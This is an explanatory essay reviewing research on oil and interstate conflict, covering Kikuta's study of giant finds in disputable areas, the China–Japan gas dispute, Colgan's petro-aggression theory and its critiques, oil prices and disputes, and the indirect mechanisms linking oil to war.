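The number of oil discoveries in a place depends partly on how much companies drill there. Companies decide where to drill partly based on geology, investment rules and politics, and they may avoid areas where they expect fighting. But they don't know whether an exploratory well will hit a giant field or come up dry. If they have drilled forty wells in each of two disputable areas and found a giant field in only one, the difference is largely luck. Kikuta used records of more than 600,000 exploratory wells to hold the number of wells fixed, and counted a field as giant if it contained more than 500 million barrels of oil or the equivalent in gas.

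Some areas have more oil underground than others, so luck alone doesn't make the comparison fair. Kikuta therefore also compared changes over time. Suppose pairs with a giant find in a disputable area had military disputes in 5 percent of years before the find and 18 percent afterwards, while the rate for pairs without such a find rose from 4 to 5 percent over the same period. The estimated effect would be the first group's 13-point rise minus the second group's 1-point rise, or 12 percentage points. Geology and old grievances do not affect this estimate as long as they stay the same.

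The sample covers 777 pairs of neighbouring states from 1946 to 2012. The outcome is whether a pair had a militarised interstate dispute (MID) of any kind in a given year, which happened in 4.6 percent of observations. This measure is broader than the one Caselli and colleagues use, since it includes threats and shows of force.

Giant finds overall had no clear effect on MIDs, but those in disputable areas raised the yearly chance of a MID by 11.69 percentage points. A pair of states that started at the sample average of 4.6 percent would then have a chance of about 16 percent. Finds that only one of the two states could claim had an effect close to zero, and Kikuta's estimates make a rise of more than about 2 points unlikely.

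The increase lasted for decades. Pairs had not been moving towards conflict before a find in a disputable area, so worsening relations probably didn't lead to the find. The increase came with the first giant find, and later ones in the same pair's disputable areas had no detectable further effect. Dry wells and small finds had much weaker effects than giant finds, which suggests that neighbours were reacting to the oil and not just to the drilling. The result also held when Kikuta controlled for drilling depth, a rough measure of technology, or left out any one pair with a giant find in a disputable area.

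Most of the additional disputes were minor clashes. Shows of force may also have increased, but Kikuta found hardly any change in threats and no effect on war.

Disputable areas are often near borders, so these results could reflect the effect of distance that Caselli and colleagues found. Kikuta checked this by dropping every giant find within 100 km of a border, and the result held. Whether more than one state could claim a field therefore seems to matter even when the field is not close to a border. Distance could still matter too. Finds that only one state could claim had no effect on average, but that average combines fields just inside the border with fields hundreds of kilometres away.

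The overall estimate also combines three kinds of area with different results. Finds in land where a neighbour's ethnic kin live clearly led to more MIDs. Finds in disputable seas had the largest estimated effect, but they were so few that the estimate is very uncertain. Finds in lost land led to more disputes over land and sea but to fewer MIDs. Kikuta suggests that these states had already fought over the land once and did not want to do so again. The figure of 11.69 points is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a particular discovery.

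### Why a find leads to clashes

One of the two explanations Kikuta considers is economic. The hold-up problem discourages companies from developing the field, and both states have to pay for larger armies to protect their claims. A clash that might settle who owns the field can therefore seem cheaper than leaving the dispute unresolved.

Giant oil discoveries that only one state could claim increased the two countries' combined share of world fuel production and resource revenue. Discoveries in disputable areas did not, which suggests that much of this oil stays in the ground. But after a discovery in a disputable area, the two countries' combined share of world military capabilities rose, while the balance between them changed little. Both seem to have armed themselves without using money from the new field. The economic explanation predicts this, but states that are clashing for any other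 reason would also arm themselves and have trouble attracting investors.

The other explanation is nationalism. People who live far from an oil field may still see it as part of the nation's wealth and regard sharing it as a betrayal. A field that the two governments could easily divide then becomes politically impossible to divide. Leaders may also use a show of force to prove to their own public or to the other state that they care about the field. Nationalism could help explain why finds in disputable areas also led to more disputes about matters other than territory, apparently after the territorial disputes had begun.

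### Two gas fields in the East China Sea

China found the Pinghu gas field in the East China Sea in 1983 and the Chunxiao field, about 70 km further south, in 1995. China claims the continental shelf as far as the Okinawa Trough, near Japan's southern islands, while Japan wants to divide the sea along the median line between the two countries. Both fields are on China's side of that line, Pinghu about 70 km from it and Chunxiao less than 5 km.

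Japan never claimed Pinghu, where China began production in 1998. A bank owned by the Japanese government even lent $120 million for the field's pipelines.

In May 2004 a Japanese newspaper, the *Tokyo Shimbun*, reported that China was building a production platform at the Chunxiao gas field. Japanese officials suspected that the deposit extended under the median line and that China could drain gas from Japan's side. Japan asked for China's geological data, and China refused. Japan then surveyed the area itself and authorised a Japanese company to drill. In September 2005 a Chinese warship near the field pointed a gun at a Japanese patrol aircraft. Nobody fired, but the incident counts as a MID. In 2008 the two governments agreed to develop fields in the area jointly, but they made little progress.

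Kikuta argues that the location of the fields explains the difference, because Japan could plausibly claim some of Chunxiao's gas but none of Pinghu's. The value of the gas can't explain it, since Pinghu was the larger field. Nationalism also seems to have played a part. Members of Japan's parliament had never mentioned Chunxiao before the newspaper report, and after it they discussed the East China Sea much more often.

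However, the dispute began nine years after the discovery, so the discovery alone did not set it off. China had also found two other fields close to the median line, Tianwaitian in 1986 and Duanqiao in 1990, and Japan claimed them only after the quarrel over Chunxiao had begun. A nearby field was evidently not enough to start a dispute without the platform and the press report. Japanese politics had also changed. The prime minister came from the ruling party's mainstream faction when China built the Pinghu platform, but from a more conservative faction by 2004.

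Japan and China also influence Kikuta's overall result more than any other pair. The two countries have a separate and more serious dispute over the Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu Islands. Kikuta's measure counts every MID between them, including those about the islands, so the estimate probably exaggerates the effect of gas in this case. Leaving out this pair does not overturn the overall result.

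### Why states may not claim oil-rich land

Lee (2024), in *Resources and Territorial Claims*, found that in South America, states were less likely to claim land with oil or minerals than land without them. Lee divided the continent into small grid cells and looked at which ones states had claimed between 1830 and 2001. If oil made territory more attractive, states should have claimed oil-rich land more often than other land.

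Lee's explanation is that citizens disagree about who would benefit. Extracting oil and minerals takes a lot of capital, so the profits tend to go to a few companies, regions or political groups. Everyone else has reason to ask why they should pay or fight for the land, which makes it hard for a leader to maintain public support for a claim that may last for decades. Land that matters for its history or strategic position is easier to present as belonging to the whole nation.

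This seems to conflict with Kikuta's argument that oil stirs up nationalism, and with Meierding's point that leaders may present an oil grab as good for everyone. People may react differently depending on whether they already think of the oil as theirs. Many Japanese thought that China was taking Japanese gas, so they didn't need to ask which company would profit. A government that wants to claim new land for its oil first has to convince people that the oil is theirs.

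Lee and Kikuta also study different stages of a dispute. Lee examines which territory states claim, and Kikuta examines what happens after someone finds oil in land or sea that two states could claim. Oil could make claims less common but the remaining disputes more dangerous, because only the most determined governments would persist. Their results do conflict in one respect, since Kikuta found more disputes after giant oil discoveries in land a state had lost. But Lee's evidence comes from one continent and includes many decades before oil was valuable, so the two results may not be comparable.

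Oil can also encourage states to settle their borders. *The Oil Blessing?*, a University of Maryland thesis on maritime boundaries, argues that when neighbours' claims at sea don't overlap, an interest in offshore oil makes them more likely to sign a boundary agreement. Companies want to know which government's licence they need before they drill, and neither state has to give up anything it has claimed. When claims already overlap, any agreement requires a visible concession. Kikuta finds that border agreements somewhat weaken the effect of oil discoveries in disputable areas, which also suggests that settling ownership before oil is found helps.

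### Clashes but not wars

These studies mostly fit the view that states do not start major wars for oil. Kikuta says the results are consistent with Meierding's finding that oil leads to spats but not wars. Because Kikuta's sample includes pairs of states that never fought, the study also shows that a giant oil find in a disputable area makes clashes more frequent. Oil is therefore more than a pretext for clashes in such places, even between states already on bad terms.

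But wars are so rare that Kikuta's test, like that of de Soysa and colleagues, could have missed an effect on them. If a pair of countries has a 0.4 percent chance of being at war in a given year, as in the data that Caselli and colleagues used, an oil find could double that chance and add only 0.4 percentage points. That increase would be very hard to distinguish from zero, though it would matter a great deal to the two countries.

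In a 2013 version of their paper, Caselli and colleagues estimated that two neighbouring countries had a 2.6 percent yearly risk of war when only one had oil and that oil was right at the border, more than six times the average. This estimate has the same weakness as their main result, because it comes mostly from comparing different pairs of neighbours. Each war is also counted once for every year it lasts, so a few long wars could account for much of the effect. Kikuta's comparison of the same pairs before and after a find is better suited to showing what oil causes, but it leaves out pairs that already had a giant field in a disputable area in 1946, so it may miss some of the oldest oil regions.

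Neither study measures the attackers' motives. A war between neighbours with oil near their border counts towards Caselli and colleagues' estimates even if the oil had nothing to do with it, and an effect on clashes does not show that either side meant to seize the field. When China pointed a gun at a patrol aircraft, for example, it was warning Japan not to interfere with a gas field that China already controlled.

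Iraq's invasion of Kuwait fits Caselli and colleagues' study better than Kikuta's. Kuwait is so small that all its oil is fairly close to Iraq, so Caselli and colleagues would expect it to be at risk, although Iraq had plenty of oil of its own. But most of Kuwait's oil was probably not disputable by Kikuta's rules, because Iraq had not governed Kuwait at any time since 1945 and Kuwait's Arab majority was not an excluded minority. Iraq still claimed the country on the basis of Ottoman history, though few other governments accepted this. A map of disputable areas can show where new oil finds are likely to cause clashes, but it would probably not have flagged Kuwait, even though the invasion came closer than any other to being a war for oil.

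## Aggression by oil-exporting states

Colgan found that oil-exporting states get into more military disputes than other states, especially as aggressors. From 1945 to 2001, the average petrostate entered 0.69 militarized interstate disputes (MIDs) a year, over 50 percent more than the average non-petrostate, which entered 0.44. Petrostates were the aggressor 94 percent more often than other states and the defender 30 percent more often. Colgan counted a state as the aggressor if it was trying to change the status quo by force, whether or not it fired first.

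Oil alone can't explain petrostates' aggression, because they behave so differently from one another. Libya repeatedly invaded Chad, while Kuwait, which had at least as much oil and military hardware, was far less aggressive. Colgan also notes in *Petro-Aggression* that until about 1970, petrostates were no more likely than other states to get into conflicts.

### Oil income and revolution

A leader who starts a war and loses it often loses power too. Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, fell within days of his army's surrender in the Falkland Islands in 1982. Colgan argues that oil income makes losing power less likely, because the central government usually controls the money and can spend it on political support. He found no petrostate leader who had lost power at home because of an aggressive foreign policy. In 1982, for example, Iraq offered to settle its war with Iran. Iran's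 leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, faced significant domestic opposition to continuing the war, but he isolated his opponents and fought on for six more years. Petrostates also spend a considerably larger share of GDP on their armed forces than other states do.

But oil also gives exporting governments reasons to avoid conflict. War can interrupt exports, and other governments can freeze an exporter's foreign assets, as the United States did to Iran during the Tehran embassy hostage crisis. Frequent disruptions also encourage buyers to switch to other suppliers or fuels. Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez threatened to stop selling oil to the United States but never did, probably because his government needed the money.

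Colgan expects these effects to roughly cancel out under most governments, but not under revolutionary ones. People who lead successful revolutions tend to tolerate risk, are used to settling political conflicts by force, and know how to mobilise a population to fight. They also tend to weaken the institutions that could restrain them. Oil income removes much of the remaining risk to the leader. Neighbouring states can't easily tell how much the new leader will demand or how far he will go to get it, which makes a peaceful deal harder to reach.

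The theory therefore predicts that a revolution makes a state more aggressive, and that it does so much more in a petrostate than elsewhere.

### Which governments count as revolutionary

Colgan needed a list of revolutionary governments that did not depend on how aggressive they were abroad. To qualify, a government had to meet two conditions. Its leader must have come to power through armed force or a mass uprising, and it must then have dramatically changed at least three of these seven things:

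- How the country chooses its chief executive, and what powers the executive has
- Who owns property
- The relationship between religion and the state
- The official ideology
- The name of the country
- The official status of ethnic groups or of women
- Whether a revolutionary council or committee governs

Colgan classed Iran's government after 1979 as revolutionary because, among other changes, it replaced the monarchy with a clerical Supreme Leader, gave the clergy political control, reduced women's inheritance rights and renamed the country. He excluded founding governments, which have no predecessor to compare them with, and leaders whom foreign powers installed after a major war.

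At least two people coded each government independently. They classified 84 of 1,076 governments as revolutionary. The data include 31 petrostates, which had revolutionary governments in 125 of their combined 804 years as petrostates.

One objection is that the first condition partly measures what Colgan is trying to explain, since a leader who took power by force may also be quick to use force abroad. Colgan checked this by comparing revolutionary leaders with those who took power by force but did not transform society, and found that the two groups behaved differently.

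### How much more aggressive they were

Colgan estimated how many disputes a typical state would start each year, holding factors such as population, income, democracy and the number of neighbours at their averages. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Non-revolutionary government | Revolutionary government |
|---|---|---|
| Not a petrostate | 0.11 (0.09–0.13) | 0.16 (0.13–0.21) |
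| Petrostate | 0.09 (0.06–0.13) | 0.39 (0.22–0.67) |

Revolution adds 0.05 disputes a year in a state without much oil, or one every twenty years. In a petrostate it adds 0.30, or about one every three years. *Quantitative impact of oil and revolution on conflict* (2013), a chapter of Colgan's book, gives a somewhat smaller estimate for petrostates, an increase of about 250 percent, compared with about 50 percent elsewhere.

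Petrostates without a revolutionary government were no more aggressive than other states, and possibly slightly less so. On these estimates, a few revolutionary governments account for almost all of the extra aggression by petrostates.

The pattern also held when Colgan compared each state only with itself at other times, and when he compared pairs of states. Oil did not seem to cause the revolutions, since among developing countries, petrostates spent 15.8 percent of years under revolutionary governments and other states 15.6 percent. Post-Soviet Russia does not fit the theory well, because it had a revolution and much oil but was not markedly more aggressive in the 1990s than the Soviet Union had been. Colgan replies that this revolution dispersed power instead of concentrating it. That is plausible and may explain this exception, but it was not part of the test, because his coding rules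 don't account for whether a revolution concentrates power.

### How much depends on the Iran–Iraq War

Most of the revolutionary petrostates were in the Middle East, and two of them, Iran and Iraq, fought each other for eight years. Jang and Smith (2021), in *Pax Petrolica?*, argued that this war was "singularly responsible" for Colgan's result. They analysed their own dataset and two from earlier studies, and concluded that oil is more likely to lead to peace than to aggression.

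Colgan (2021), in *Oil and War*, replied to Jang and Smith's critique and described their test. They added a variable that marks eighteen observations, Iran and Iraq in each year from 1980 to 1988. The variable estimates the level of conflict in those observations separately, so they no longer raise the estimate for revolutionary petrostates in general. That estimate was then no longer statistically significant.

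Colgan had already run similar checks in 2010. He left out Iran, then Iraq, and separately controlled for the Tanker War, in which both countries attacked shipping in the Persian Gulf. None of these checks changed his results much. But each time he left out one country, the other's disputes stayed in the data, whereas Jang and Smith set aside both countries' war years at once. The control for the Tanker War comes closer to their test, but it covers only part of the Iran-Iraq War.

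Researchers count disputes in a way that gives this war a lot of weight. Kim and Woods built on Colgan's data in *Gas on the Fire* and found that Iran was the aggressor in 23 separate disputes in 1987 alone. Many were with distant countries such as Norway, South Korea and Liberia, probably because Iran was attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. Spread over the 125 years of revolutionary rule in petrostates, those 23 disputes come to 0.18 a year, almost half of the estimated rate of 0.39. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the estimate comes from a model with other controls, but they show how much a single year can matter. That year can't be the only reason for Colgan's result, though, because the result also held when he recorded only whether a state had started any dispute in a given year, which counts Iran's 23 disputes as one.

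Iraq had a revolutionary leader and a large oil income when it attacked Iran in 1980, so the attack is exactly what Colgan's theory predicts. This is a good argument against excluding the war completely. Any theory of aggression will also look weaker without its largest case. But most of the disputes between 1981 and 1988 happened because the two countries were already at war, so they are weak evidence of why states start conflicts. The fairest approach would be to count Iraq's attack once and leave out the disputes that followed from it.

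That would leave some evidence for Colgan's theory, but not much. Iraq also invaded Kuwait, and Libya fought four border wars with Chad and supported insurgencies in at least thirty countries. These cases are unrelated to disputes over Gulf shipping, but they come from only two governments. Jang and Smith's finding means that the threefold difference is unreliable as a worldwide average. It doesn't prove that revolutionary petrostates are no more aggressive than other states, since an estimate can lose statistical significance because few cases remain.

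Smith and David Waldner raise the same problem about research on oil more broadly in a book cited in H-Diplo's *Roundtable 16-5* (2024). Their findings suggest that analysts have mistaken a few unusual Middle Eastern cases for a global relationship. Smith also co-wrote the critique of Colgan, so the book is not independent support for it.

The timing of the gap is consistent with both explanations. Petrostates began to have more disputes than other states around the time that oil prices rose and exporting governments took over much of the industry from foreign companies. That fits Colgan's emphasis on oil income, but the Iran–Iraq War also falls in that period, so Jang and Smith would expect a similar pattern.

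Colgan and his critics agree more about petrostates without revolutionary governments. Colgan estimated that these states start slightly fewer disputes than comparable states, though the difference was not significant when he compared each state only with itself over time. This is his best-supported finding, and it is evidence against the idea that oil income makes governments aggressive in general.

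### Total oil and oil per person

Colgan's explanation depends on what a leader can do with oil money at home. Strüver and Wegenast (2018), in *The Hard Power of Natural Resources*, put more weight on what oil does for a state's power abroad. They studied pairs of states from 1946 to 2001 and measured each state's oil in several ways, including production, reserves, exports and dependence on oil. According to PoliSciData's *Oil Wealth Raises The Risk Of Interstate Military Disputes*, disputes were more likely when a state had more oil in total or depended more heavily on it, but not when it produced more oil per person.

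Suppose one country has a million people and produces a million barrels of oil a day, while another has 40 million people and produces 4 million barrels. The small country produces ten times as much oil per person, so its government can more easily afford to keep everyone content. But the large country has four times as much money for weapons, many more potential soldiers, and more influence over countries that need its oil. If oil led to conflict mainly by letting leaders buy off their whole population, the small country should be the more dangerous one, but Strüver and Wegenast's results suggest that it isn't.

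This is evidence against only one version of Colgan's theory, because a leader may not need to buy off everyone. Paying the army and a few thousand important supporters might be enough, and a leader's ability to do that depends more on total income than on income per person. The results are also hard to reconcile with the study by Caselli and colleagues, who rarely found an effect of a country's total oil once they accounted for where the oil was. Countries with a lot of oil are more likely to have some near a border, so the apparent effect of total oil could partly be an effect of location.

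### Protection by powerful importers

Another explanation is that exporters behave aggressively because powerful importers let them. De Soysa and colleagues argue that importers such as the United States protect exporters and tolerate a good deal of bad behaviour to keep the oil flowing. This creates a moral hazard, in which exporters take more risks because they are shielded from the consequences. It should lead to more small disputes but fewer wars, because an exporter that goes too far could still lose its protection or its customers.

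In one model, an oil exporter considers attacking a third country whose policies a powerful importer prefers to the exporter's. If the exporter sells very little oil, the importer would lose little by intervening, so the exporter holds back. If it sells a great deal, it also holds back, because a conflict would put too much income at risk. An attack is most likely when the exporter sells enough to discourage intervention but not so much that it would lose too much income in a conflict. Even then, the exporter will attack only if its aims differ sharply from the other country's.

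Their statistical results partly support this. With all the controls included, exporters had nearly 50 percent higher odds than other states of starting a dispute with a country that did not export oil. Exporters were no more likely than other states to be the target of a dispute, and much less likely to be the target of a war. When the possible attacker did not export oil, the odds of war against an exporter were about 77 percent lower than against other states.

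The evidence that exporters are safe from each other is much weaker. De Soysa and colleagues conclude that pairs of exporters fight fewer wars, but the estimates in their table add up to a higher risk for two exporters than for two states without oil. When they did not treat pairs of exporters separately, the reduction in an exporter's odds of being attacked fell to about 40 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Iraq attacked two other exporters, Iran and Kuwait. The United States and its allies reversed the invasion of Kuwait within months, but the war with Iran went on for eight years, even though it threatened much of the world's oil supply.

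The Tanker War could also have influenced de Soysa and colleagues' finding about small disputes. For example, a clash between Iran and Norway over a ship would count as an exporter starting a low-level dispute with a country that was not a major power. They checked whether their results depended on conflicts with Israel, civil wars or the years after the Cold War, but did not report a similar check for the Iran–Iraq War.

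They also compared how often countries voted the same way in the United Nations General Assembly. Exporters disagreed with the United States more often than other countries did, but were less likely to become its rivals. De Soysa and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States tolerates policies from exporters that it would resist from others. It could also mean that exporters avoid escalating disagreements with an important customer.

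American actions since their data end suggest that this tolerance has limits. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, joined the air campaign against Qadhafi's government in Libya in 2011, and in 2026 captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and attacked Iran. Maduro's capture is consistent with their model, in which an importer becomes more willing to replace a hostile leader as the amount of oil at stake falls. By 2026 Venezuela's output had collapsed and the United States had become a net exporter of petroleum, so it had much less to lose from removing Maduro than it would have had from removing his predecessor, Hugo Chávez.

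### Exporters with great-power allies

Kim and Woods object that de Soysa and colleagues treat all exporters as equally safe. They expect exporters allied with a great power to be more aggressive, for three reasons. Other states are less likely to retaliate against a great power's ally. The exporter may be able to drag the great power into a conflict. The great power also has more to lose from a quarrel with the exporter, because it depends on the relationship for oil, arms sales or influence.

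A great power, even one with plenty of oil, also wants to keep the exporter out of its rivals' hands, and exporters can take advantage of this. In the 1960s the United States hesitated to give Iran a second package of credit at a lower interest rate. Iran's ruler, Mohammad Reza Shah, signed a trade credit agreement with the Soviet Union in 1965, and in 1967 the United States gave him $50 million in credit at 5 percent.

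Kim and Woods tested their theory by adding alliances with the United States or the Soviet Union to Colgan's data, counting only American alliances after 1991. An alliance raised an oil state's chance of being the aggressor in at least one dispute in any given year from 9.6 to 13.4 percent. This is an increase of about 40 percent, but only about one more year with a dispute every 25 years. Alliances had no significant effect on states without oil. Oil states without allies were less aggressive than average, so an alliance brought them up to about the level of other states.

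States may also seek allies because they already have dangerous neighbours. Kim and Woods tried to rule this out by controlling for long-running rivalries, which weakened the estimated effect and left it just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This estimate also changed when they included Iran in 1987, which they had left out. Their main result didn't change when they included it, but that result is based on only 211 yearly observations of allied oil states. Kim and Woods also defined alliances broadly, including non-aggression pacts and promises to consult in a crisis, which don't oblige a great power to defend anyone.

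Their main example is Iran's seizure of three small islands near the Strait of Hormuz in 1971. Two sheikhdoms under British protection, Sharjah and Ras al-Khaimah, also claimed the islands. Britain had announced that it would end its defence commitments in the Gulf that year, and Iran occupied the islands on 30 November, the last day Britain was bound by treaty to defend them.

Colgan's theory doesn't explain this case, because the shah was not a revolutionary. Kim and Woods emphasise his alliance with the United States. President Richard Nixon liked him, wanted regional allies to take over more of the work of keeping order, and worried that the Soviet Union might gain influence over Iran's oil. The shah therefore had good reason to expect Washington not to object.

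But Iran might well have taken the islands without an American ally. It had claimed them for decades, they overlooked the route its oil exports took, and the two sheikhdoms could not have stopped it. The date of the invasion suggests that Britain's promise to defend the islands had held Iran back. American tolerance probably made the decision easier, but the case doesn't show that Iran needed it.

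### Whether high prices embolden exporters

If oil income makes governments more aggressive, they should start more disputes when oil is expensive. This is a useful test because most exporters have little control over the world price. The newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman called a version of this idea the First Law of Petropolitics, and the political scientist Cullen Hendrix described in Good Authority how he set out to test it.

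In *Oil Prices and Interstate Conflict Behavior*, Hendrix studied 153 countries from 1947 to 2001. When oil prices were higher, oil exporters had significantly more disputes, while other countries had either fewer disputes or no change. The later version, *Oil Prices and Interstate Conflict* (2015), reached a similar result by reanalysing Colgan's study and one by the political scientist Jessica Weeks.

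The American Interest's *Do High Oil Prices Mean More International Conflict* (2018) estimates that an $18.60 rise in the oil price from its average of $33.81 a barrel increases disputes by 13 percent. A state that would otherwise have 0.69 disputes a year, the average for petrostates in Colgan's data, would have one more dispute about every eleven years. This is a small change for a price increase of more than half.

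Blankenship, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil Prices and International Conflict*, found the opposite. They predicted that a petrostate would start 0.025 disputes a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.016–0.034) when the oil price was one standard deviation below its average, and 0.012 (0.007–0.016) when it was one standard deviation above. The fall by half is more informative than the rates themselves, which are model predictions with other factors held fixed and are well below the average of about 0.1 disputes a year in the underlying data.

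They considered three reasons why cheap oil might lead to conflict. Exporters may fight each other over a shrinking market. A government that looks weak because it has lost income may use force to show that it is still strong. Or a leader may start a quarrel abroad to distract the public from economic trouble at home. Petrostates were more likely to target other petrostates when prices were low, which fits the first reason best. The obvious example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which followed a period of low prices.

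### How the two results could both come from the same history

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted disputes. Colgan's data record Iran as the aggressor in 23 disputes in 1987, but no petrostate in the data Blankenship and colleagues used started more than three in any year. They used a newer version of the MID dataset and counted disputes that a state initiated, whereas Colgan counted those in which it wanted to change the status quo. A few years of intense conflict can therefore strongly affect one study's results and barely affect another's.

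The results also depend on whether researchers compare petrostates with other states. Suppose that petrostates start 10 disputes a year when oil is cheap and 8 when it later becomes expensive. Meanwhile, disputes started by all other states fall from 50 to 30 a year for a reason unrelated to oil, such as the end of the Cold War. A researcher who looks only at petrostates will find that they start fewer disputes when prices are high, but one who compares them with other states will find that they have become relatively more aggressive, because their disputes have risen from 20% to about 27% of the number started by others. Hendrix's approach relies on comparing exporters with other countries, while the main finding of Blankenship and colleagues concerns how many disputes petrostates start.

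The period covered is a less likely explanation. Hendrix's data stop in 2001, just before a decade in which oil became much more expensive. But Blankenship and colleagues got similar results when they reran their analysis on data ending in 2004 and controlled for revolutionary governments.

Wars can raise the price of oil. The Iran–Iraq War began in 1980, when oil was already very expensive, and cut exports from both countries. A researcher who matches disputes with that year's oil price could mistake this for evidence that high prices made the two countries more aggressive. The war could therefore have exaggerated Hendrix's result as well as Colgan's, particularly since Hendrix reanalysed Colgan's study.

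An exporter may spend the money from an oil boom on weapons and use them several years later, after the price has fallen. Iraq built up its army with oil income and then invaded Kuwait when it was short of money. The earlier high prices also helped make the invasion possible, but in the data it looks like a conflict caused by low prices alone.

More data on individual countries won't easily settle the question, because every exporter faces roughly the same world price in a given year. A study of thirty petrostates over fifty years has 1,500 observations but only fifty annual prices, and most of the variation comes from a few large rises and falls. Other events happened at the same time, including revolutions, wars and the end of the Cold War. So neither study is a reliable guide to whether higher fuel prices, for example from AI demand, would make exporters more or less aggressive.

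## Other ways oil contributes to war

Oil can contribute to a war even when nobody is trying to capture an oil field. In *Fueling the Fire* (2013), Colgan lists eight mechanisms that link oil to international conflict. They include wars to seize oil and petro-aggression, but most of the others are less direct.

| Mechanism | How oil leads to conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource war | A state uses force to acquire oil reserves | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait (1990) |
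| Petro-aggression | Oil income protects leaders from opposition at home, so they take more risks abroad | Libya's wars with Chad (1978–87) |
| Spread of civil wars | A civil war in a petrostate draws in other states | NATO's intervention in Libya (2011) |
| Financing of insurgents | An exporter spends oil money on armed groups abroad | Iran's funding of Hezbollah in Lebanon |
| Market domination | A state fights to stop another from controlling too much of the world's oil | The US-led war against Iraq (1991) |
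| Control of transit routes | States clash over the shipping lanes or pipelines that carry oil | The Tanker War in the Persian Gulf (1984–88) |
| Grievances | The presence of foreign workers in a petrostate helps extremists to recruit | Al-Qaeda in Saudi Arabia |
| Obstacles to cooperation | An importer that wants good relations with a petrostate blocks joint action against it | China's resistance to UN sanctions on Sudan over Darfur (2004–07) |

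Some of these mechanisms lead to war only through several steps. For example, al-Qaeda recruited people who resented the presence of foreigners in Saudi Arabia, including American soldiers, and the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 because its rulers were sheltering al-Qaeda. The invasion had nothing to do with Afghan oil. *Energy and International Conflict* (Colgan and Stockbruegger, 2021) also connects oil with the rise of the Islamic State, which sold oil from fields it had captured in Syria.

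There is some statistical evidence that oil draws other states into civil wars. Peace Science Digest reports research that found foreign intervention was up to 100 times more likely when the country at war had large oil reserves and the intervening state needed a lot of oil. The 100-fold figure can't apply to civil wars in general, because outsiders intervened in two-thirds of those between 1945 and 1997. It probably compares the most likely interveners with the least likely.

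### How many wars are connected to oil

Colgan used the eight mechanisms to estimate that a quarter to a half of interstate wars since 1973 were connected to oil. Columbia University's *War and the Oil Price Cycle* (2016) gives the period as 1973 to 2012. A researcher makes such an estimate by counting the wars in which at least one of the mechanisms was at work.

A rough recount shows why the range is so wide. The Correlates of War Project lists twenty-one interstate wars that began between 1973 and 2007. Six of them, or 29 percent, have fairly clear links to oil: the Iran–Iraq War; the Gulf War; the 2003 invasion of Iraq; Libya's war with Chad over the Aouzou Strip; the war between Uganda and Tanzania, in which Libya sent troops to help Uganda; and the foreign intervention in oil-producing Angola.

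Another four wars have looser links to oil. Arab oil money helped to arm Egypt and Syria in 1973, Somalia in 1977 and the Palestinian forces that Israel fought in Lebanon in 1982. Al-Qaeda's recruitment in Saudi Arabia connects oil with the invasion of Afghanistan. Including these four raises the share to 48 percent. Colgan may have judged individual wars differently, but any such estimate depends heavily on how close a link has to be to count.

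A war can be connected to oil without oil having caused it. Libya joined the war between Uganda and Tanzania months after it began, so Libyan oil money can't have started it. A long list of mechanisms also makes coincidences more likely. If each of the eight mechanisms appeared in 5 percent of wars by chance, about a third of wars (1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent) would have at least one connection to oil, even if oil had caused none of them. The estimate, like any list of wars, also leaves out similar cases that stayed peaceful.

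Meierding's finding that states have hardly ever gone to war to seize oil concerns only one of the eight mechanisms. Colgan largely agrees with her about that mechanism and writes that people often exaggerate the threat of such wars. Meierding asks what the attacker wanted, while Colgan asks whether oil contributed in any way. So both can be right about the Iran–Iraq War, which Meierding classifies as a red herring and Colgan as a case of petro-aggression.

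In the Belfer Center brief, Colgan complains that Americans debating the 1991 and 2003 wars with Iraq focused on whether the United States was fighting to possess oil, and that neither side paid much attention to how oil had shaped the conditions that led to war.

### Control of transit routes

Much of the world's oil has to pass through a few narrow straits, canals and pipelines. A state beside one of these bottlenecks can stop far more oil than it produces, and importers may use force to prevent that.

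The Suez Crisis is an example of a war that began partly over an oil route. In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, which carried about two-thirds of Western Europe's oil. Britain and France attacked Egypt that autumn together with Israel, which had its own reasons. Egypt responded by sinking ships in the canal, which closed it for about five months and interrupted the oil supply that Britain and France had wanted to protect.

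In the Tanker War of the 1980s, Iran and Iraq attacked merchant ships as part of a war that had started for other reasons. Iran exported almost all its oil through the Persian Gulf, so from 1984 Iraq systematically attacked tankers that called at Iranian ports. Iraq exported its own oil by pipeline, mostly through Turkey, so Iran had no Iraqi tankers to attack and instead attacked ships trading with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which were lending Iraq money. The two countries hit more than 400 ships and killed hundreds of sailors.

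These attacks brought the United States into the conflict. Kuwait asked both superpowers for protection. In 1987 the United States put eleven Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag so that its navy could escort them, partly to keep the Soviet Union from taking on that role. In April 1988 an Iranian mine nearly sank an American frigate. Four days later the US navy destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and sank or crippled several Iranian vessels. In July the crew of an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

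During the Tanker War, the United States and Iran fought over the transport of oil, although they had no dispute over who owned it. Their clashes caused far fewer than 1,000 battle deaths, so they do not count as a separate interstate war. Iran did not close the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, which it needed for its own exports. Oil was much cheaper at the end of the Tanker War than when Iraq attacked Iran in 1980.

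### Market domination and the Gulf War

An importer may fight to stop another state from controlling oil, even if it doesn't want to own the oil. In 1990 Iraq and Kuwait together had about a fifth of the world's known reserves. Saudi Arabia, whose main fields are not far from Kuwait, had another quarter. A ruler who controlled all three could have raised the world price by cutting production, or influenced importers by threatening to do so.

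Colgan argues in *Partial Hegemony* that the United States uses its forces in the Gulf to keep the region's oil fields divided among many rulers, so that none can build a monopoly. It accepts Kuwait's rulers owning Kuwait's oil, but it would not let Iraq add that oil to its own. The United States lost control over prices to OPEC in the 1970s, but it kept this arrangement and expanded its military presence in the region in the decades that followed.

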